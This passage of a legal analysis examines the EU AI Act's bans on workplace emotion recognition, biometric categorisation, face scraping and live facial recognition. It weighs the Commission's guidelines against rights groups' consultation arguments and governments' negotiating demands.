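Respondents asked whether "workplace" included remote work, gig work and customers. The Commission defined it as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by an employer or other organisation. The definition includes cars, shops and building sites, and covers contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. Software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls is illegal, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict.

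Whether the ban applies often depends on whose emotions the system reads, and why:

| Setting | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking agents' anger | Tracking callers' anger or impatience |
| Supermarket | Tracking employees' happiness | Spotting customers who seem about to commit a robbery, with safeguards for staff |
| Language app that reads emotions | A school requires students to use it | People use it on their own |
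| Wearable that measures stress | General monitoring of staff | Monitoring where stress creates a specific danger, such as near hazardous machines |

The Commission also interpreted the ban as covering job applicants and people on probation, as Access Now had demanded. Access Now had cited HireVue, a video-interview system used by firms such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever, which it said discriminated against disabled people with unusual facial expressions or speech. The example was out of date, since HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Part of Access Now's complaint was also about personality tests, which don't measure emotion. But it is right to cover applicants, because an applicant who needs a job is hardly freer to refuse than an employee.

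The Commission interpreted the ban strictly for stress and well-being. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to measure motivation or job satisfaction, even with good intentions. Some respondents had seen benefits for mental-health support, but an employee might not want their employer to know about their depression, and a false alarm could damage their career.

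Businesses got more of what they wanted on customers. AIOTI had asked the Commission to keep customer service, film test screenings and robots that react to customers' faces outside the ban. The Commission agreed that emotion recognition used on customers is generally outside it, although using their emotions to manipulate or exploit them may break other bans. Analysing customers can still affect staff, because a manager who is barred from measuring call-centre agents' moods can rank them by how angry their callers are. The Commission also accepts that systems aimed at the public, such as aggression detection in a stadium, will sometimes analyse staff too. It leaves these systems outside the ban if assessing staff is not their main purpose, and expects the operator to protect employees from harm.

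The Commission also allows emotion recognition in some kinds of training, which has no basis in the wording of Article 5(1)(f). A call centre may use it to train its agents if the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect pay, promotion or anything else in the working relationship. The same goes for role-play in the training of actors and teachers, under similar terms. These uses may be harmless, since the employer gains no power from them. But the Act provides exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission itself wants to interpret narrowly, so a company that relies on the training exception takes a legal risk.

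### The border guard's workplace

Access Now and ECNL argued that the ban covers iBorderCTRL, an EU-funded pilot project that tried to detect lies in border interviews from travellers' faces. They reasoned that the border is a workplace because the guard works there, and that the guard has great power over the traveller. CEPS lists iBorderCTRL among the notable examples in the replies, but the two groups described it in identical words, so their replies are not independent of each other.

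The argument has some basis in the text. Article 5(1)(f) refers to "a natural person" in the area of the workplace, not to a worker, and the Commission itself counts shops and stadiums as workplaces. But if one person's job makes a place a workplace for everyone in it, the ban would also cover every shopper and hospital patient, and limiting it to work and education would have almost no effect. Recital 44 concerns power that comes from employment or education, and a traveller is neither the guard's employee nor a student. Access Now also weakened its own case by complaining elsewhere in the same reply that the ban does not cover migration control.

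The Commission did not adopt the argument, and its examples about customers contradict it. iBorderCTRL would fall under the ban only if it read the guards' emotions.

### National authorities

The AP asked the public about this ban in late 2024 and published a summary of the replies on 20 February 2025, two weeks after the Commission's guidelines. Respondents again complained of unclear definitions, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. In April the AP opened a consultation on emotion recognition in consumer devices and customer service, which the ban leaves legal. The consultation excluded work and education, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence*. In July the AP called the technology "dubious and risky" and asked for strict regulation, according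 to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). The AP is therefore unlikely to interpret the ban's exceptions generously.

Denmark's agency for digital government completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry, in September 2026 (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

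## Biometric categorisation and the exceptions for police and national security

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, sexual orientation, sex life or membership of a trade union. This includes software that guesses users' politics from the photos they upload so that a campaign can send them targeted messages. The list of traits is closed, so software that guesses a person's age from a photograph is not covered by this ban.

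The ban covers only inferences drawn from a person's body or behaviour. The European Commission places clothes and accessories outside it, so software may infer religion from a headscarf or a cross on a necklace, but not from a face or a tattoo. The Act defines biometric categorisation by the use of biometric data, which does not include what a person wears, though either kind of inference may harm the person just as much.

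CEPS counted 109 consultation respondents who wanted the Commission to clarify what individual categorisation means, 109 who asked about the list of traits, and 93 who asked about the exception.

### Labelling and the police

The exception at the end of Article 5(1)(g) has two halves, joined by "or". It exempts:

- "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" that relies on biometric data, with images given as an example of a dataset
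- "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement"

The dispute is about whether the last six words limit both halves of the exception or only the second. In the questionnaire, the AI Office described the exception as covering labelling and filtering, "including in the field of law enforcement". The AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition objected that the exception applies only to law enforcement. Access Now's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines on the application of the definition* (2024) makes the same objection. The Commission still kept "including" in both the summary table and the detailed section of the guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a law firm's commentary, also reads the guidelines as extending the exception beyond the police.

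The rights groups' reading is possible but probably wrong, and they were wrong to call the text clear. A limit at the end of a phrase can apply to everything before it, as in "cars and lorries in Belgium". But each half of the exception has its own object, so the limit more naturally applies to the second half alone. Recital 30 also counts against the groups. It says that sorting images by eye or hair colour "can for example be used" in law enforcement, and "for example" makes little sense if only the police may do it. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret ambiguous wording.

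On the more natural reading, however, the limit belongs only to the second half, so the police have a separate permission to categorise biometric data, to which the words "lawfully acquired" do not apply. Taken literally, this would let the police infer anyone's religion from their face. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) interpreted the exception in roughly this way in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, and wrote that police "will be free to use the systems".

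The Commission reads the police exception more narrowly, as covering the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. For example, police may sort suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims, or by the shape of an abuser's hands to find suspects. The Act's legal basis supports this reading. The legislators used the EU's data-protection powers as the basis for the rules on police use of biometric categorisation. There would have been no point in doing so if the ban never applied to the police.

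The choice between "only" and "including" affects few systems, because most sorting of images does not infer a listed trait and so needs no exception. The Commission's examples of permitted labelling include sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer, which would be legal on either reading. According to CEPS, many respondents argued that police systems could use the exception as long as they did not infer race or religion, but in that case the ban would not apply and the systems would need no exception.

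Testing for ethnic bias, by contrast, needs the exception if ethnicity counts as race. A developer of face-recognition software may use AI to infer people's ethnic groups from their faces, to check whether its training photos include enough people from each group. The rights groups' reading would allow only the police to run such a test, even though these groups campaign against discriminatory AI. The Commission allows this labelling and adds that the Act's rules on data quality may even require it.

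### Labelling, ethnicity and gender identity

Access Now wanted the Commission to draw a strict line between labelling and inference. Under its proposal, the owner of a lawfully acquired dataset that already recorded people's gender or union membership could filter by those attributes, but nobody could infer them from faces or voices. Developers could still test for bias by asking people to state their ethnicity, which would often be more accurate than inferring it. But the Act allows labelling "based on biometric data", which suggests that a label may come from the face itself.

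Access Now's worry is still reasonable, because the Commission does not explain the limits of labelling. An advertiser could call its users' photos a dataset and their sexual orientation a label. The Commission's examples make clear that this is illegal, but they do not explain why it is not labelling. One workable test would be whether anyone uses the label to treat the person in the photo differently. This would allow labels used to check a system for bias, but not labels used to target adverts. The Act contains no such test, so a regulator would have to derive it from the purpose of the ban.

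Access Now and the coalition also wanted the ban to cover inferences about ethnicity and gender identity, because these could lead to inferences about race and about sex life or sexual orientation. The Commission did not explicitly adopt either demand.

The argument about ethnicity is good, since it is hard to imagine software that infers race without sorting people into ethnic groups. The Commission seems to partly accept it, because it illustrates the exception with the labelling of ethnic groups, which would need an exception only if ethnicity counted as race. But the EU's data-protection law for police lists ethnic origin separately from race, so the legislators may have left ethnicity out of the ban on purpose.

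The argument about gender identity is weaker, because a person's gender identity does not reveal whom they are attracted to. Software that claimed to detect transgender people could do serious harm, but legislators would have to add it to the list to ban it.

### Dialect recognition in German asylum procedures

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to check whether they come from where they say they do. Access Now argued that the ban covers this system because voice data are biometric, the software infers speakers' ethnicity by assigning them to a country of origin, and ethnicity should count as race.

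The first two steps are sound. The Act's definition of biometric data includes voice, the software assesses each applicant individually, and *Recital 16* lists language among the categories that biometric categorisation may use. The labelling exception would not help the office either, because one applicant's recording is hardly a dataset.

But a country of origin is not an ethnic group, since a Syrian may be Arab, Kurdish or Armenian. Language appears in recital 16 but not in the ban's closed list, which suggests that the legislators left it out deliberately. The European Commission evidently does not equate origin with race, because it considers a system that claims to deduce race from a voice illegal, but not one that analyses crime victims' DNA "in view of their origin". Access Now would have a stronger case if the office used the software to tell Kurds from Arabs among Syrian applicants.

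If the system works as Access Now describes, a court would probably not find that it breaks the ban. It could still be unreliable, because someone who grew up in exile or near a border may speak the dialect of another country. A wrong result could make an honest applicant look like a liar. The system is probably high-risk, but the duties for such systems do not start before December 2027.

Access Now's other example, DeepFace, fits the ban much better. It is a software library that can predict a person's race from a photo. A landlord who ran it on photos of prospective tenants would be directly inferring a trait listed in the ban. But a developer who used the same function to check a training set for bias could rely on the exception.

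### Shops, clinics and banks

Some respondents worried about systems that infer a sensitive trait by accident. CEPS gives marketing analytics, customer segmentation and workplace monitoring as examples. It also reports fears that the ban would obstruct patient management and compliance with financial rules.

The Commission answered that the ban covers only systems that have inferring a listed trait "as their objective". Suppose a shop's software groups customers by facial features and one group happens to be mostly people of one race. The ban does not apply if nobody designed or used the software to infer race. The Act's wording supports this, because the ban on categorisation, unlike the one on manipulation, does not mention effects. Respondents had asked for a threshold at which an indirect inference becomes illegal, but the Commission did not provide one.

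A shop may count its customers by age and gender because neither is on the list of traits the ban covers. Counting them by ethnicity is riskier because the Commission treats such demographic estimates as individual categorisation. Keeping customers anonymous does not avoid the problem, since categorisation does not require identifying anyone. An ethnicity count falls outside the ban only if the system classifies the whole group without looking at individuals.

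The ban affects health care and finance less. Skin colour can matter to a diagnosis, and the Commission explicitly allows doctors to use it. A bank that compares a customer's face with a passport photo is verifying the customer's identity, not categorising the customer. The Act also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets online shoppers see how a product would look on them.

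The Commission was too permissive about categorising people by skin colour outside medicine. It states without qualification that the ban does not cover systems that categorise people by skin or eye colour. The ban would therefore allow a nightclub to use a door camera to pick out people with dark skin, although the Commission justifies the ban by the risk that someone will deny people a service because of their supposed race. Anti-discrimination law would forbid turning them away, but a regulator should also be able to treat skin colour as a stand-in for race where the context leaves no other explanation.

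### What governments wanted

Maggiore and colleagues used over 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors to trace how governments won their exceptions in the Act. The documents concern the negotiation of the Act in 2022 and 2023, so they are not evidence of lobbying over the guidelines, which came out more than a year later.

| Subject | What governments asked for | What the final law contains |
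|---|---|---|
| National security | France wanted an exclusion "at all costs"; eight other governments later supported it | An exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| Emotion recognition | Denmark wanted a ban only where there was a risk of discrimination; the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were critical of including the police | A ban limited to work and education, which leaves police and border authorities free to use it on the public |
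| Biometric categorisation | France wanted to be able to search for extremists and terrorist suspects by a badge or accessory that shows their beliefs | An exception for labelling and for law enforcement |
| Live facial recognition | Greece wanted to exclude prisons and border zones; France and six others wanted a longer list of crimes | Prisons and border controls excluded; a list of 16 crimes |

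The law resembles the governments' requests, which suggests that they had influence. An unnamed source from the European Parliament told the journalists that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it". But several governments failed to get dozens more crimes added to the list, and Greece got less than it asked for, because the ban on live recognition still applies to the streets and forests near a border crossing. France may not have needed an exception for badges, since the Commission now places accessories outside biometric categorisation for everyone.

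France cited violent extremism and terrorism as reasons, and Denmark said that any ban must be proportionate. Governments could also point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. France's economic argument, that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights played no role, was less convincing because a company that moved would still have to obey the Act to sell its systems in the EU.

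Little is public about what governments wanted from the guidelines. They could comment through the AI Board, but no record of their comments appears to be available. The Dutch government answered the questionnaire of the European Commission (2024) on behalf of its ministries and of local and regional authorities, and published its answers in Rijksoverheid's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines on the application of the definition* (2024). It did not mention biometric categorisation. On live facial recognition, it was closer to the rights groups than to France, because it wanted a more precise definition of "real-time" so that police could not avoid the ban by adding a minor delay.

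### Where national security ends

The European Commission interprets the national-security exclusion as depending on the purpose for which an AI system is used. The exclusion covers a private contractor that works for an intelligence service, but not a police force that investigates crime. The Commission adopts the Court of Justice's definition of national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. Europol and the EU's border agency Frontex always fall under the AI Act.

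The word "exclusively" matters most for systems with several uses. If an intelligence service installs cameras with live facial recognition in a railway station to gather intelligence on a terrorist network, the Act does not apply. If the police then borrow the system for a day to look for pickpockets, the Act applies to that use, and they break the ban because pickpocketing is not on the list of crimes. A manufacturer that sells the system for both purposes must comply with the Act from the start, although the intelligence service may still use the system freely for its own work.

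This contradicts one of Maggiore and colleagues' main warnings, that police with national-security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate protests. Under the Act, preventing threats to public security is law enforcement, so the Act normally covers the policing of protests. Terrorism is harder to classify because it is a matter of both law enforcement and national security. Police who use live recognition to look for a suspected bomber need a national law and an authorisation, whereas an intelligence service looking for the same person needs neither under the Act. A government could therefore avoid the safeguards by assigning the search to its intelligence service.

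The Dutch digital-rights lawyer Anton Ekker told the journalists that the exceptions would have little practical effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. He rejected the idea that whatever the Act exempts is allowed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, added that the Court of Justice interprets national security narrowly and has held private companies to EU law even when they worked for that purpose. This case law makes it harder for a government to call ordinary policing national security, though the AI Act still expressly excludes contractors doing national security work.

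Ekker is right about the law. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised the more practical concern that oversight usually starts only after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. This is a serious problem with intelligence work, since people rarely learn that a camera has identified them.

### Face scraping and live facial recognition

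Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. The coalition feared a loophole for Clearview AI, which markets its face searches to police, and PimEyes, a face search engine. It said that such companies claim to store only web addresses or biographical details, and asked the Commission to delete its proposed definition of a database. The Commission kept the definition but added that a database may be temporary or decentralised and need not be used only for face recognition. Its example of an illegal system, which scrapes faces from Facebook and YouTube and converts them into mathematical representations, closely resembles Clearview. PimEyes is more likely to escape the ban, because the Commission regards a system that searches the internet for the face in a given photo as targeted. However, Access Now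 said that PimEyes compares photos with its own existing database. If so, the company collected the faces before anyone asked about a particular person, and the defence should fail. The coalition also wanted scraping limited to faces linked to a crime, but the Commission allows searches for any pre-defined group, as long as nobody uses them to build a general database step by step.

Article 5(1)(h) bans live facial recognition for law enforcement in public places, with listed exceptions. The coalition had three main demands about this ban and got one of them. The Commission agreed that police cannot claim passers-by are actively involved in being identified just because posters announce the cameras. It did not adopt the demand that recognition count as "real-time" for at least 24 hours after filming. It considers a delay significant enough for recognition to no longer be "real-time" at least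 when the person has probably left the place. This test reflects the special danger of live recognition, that police can act on a mistake at once, but it would let them identify protesters soon after a demonstration ends. Such later searches are legal but high-risk, and the Commission gives the example of searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident. The coalition's third demand, to ban the development of live systems for export, had no basis in the text, because Article 5(1)(h) bans only their use. Companies may even sell these systems within the EU, subject to the high-risk rules, but police may use them only in countries that have passed a law to allow it.
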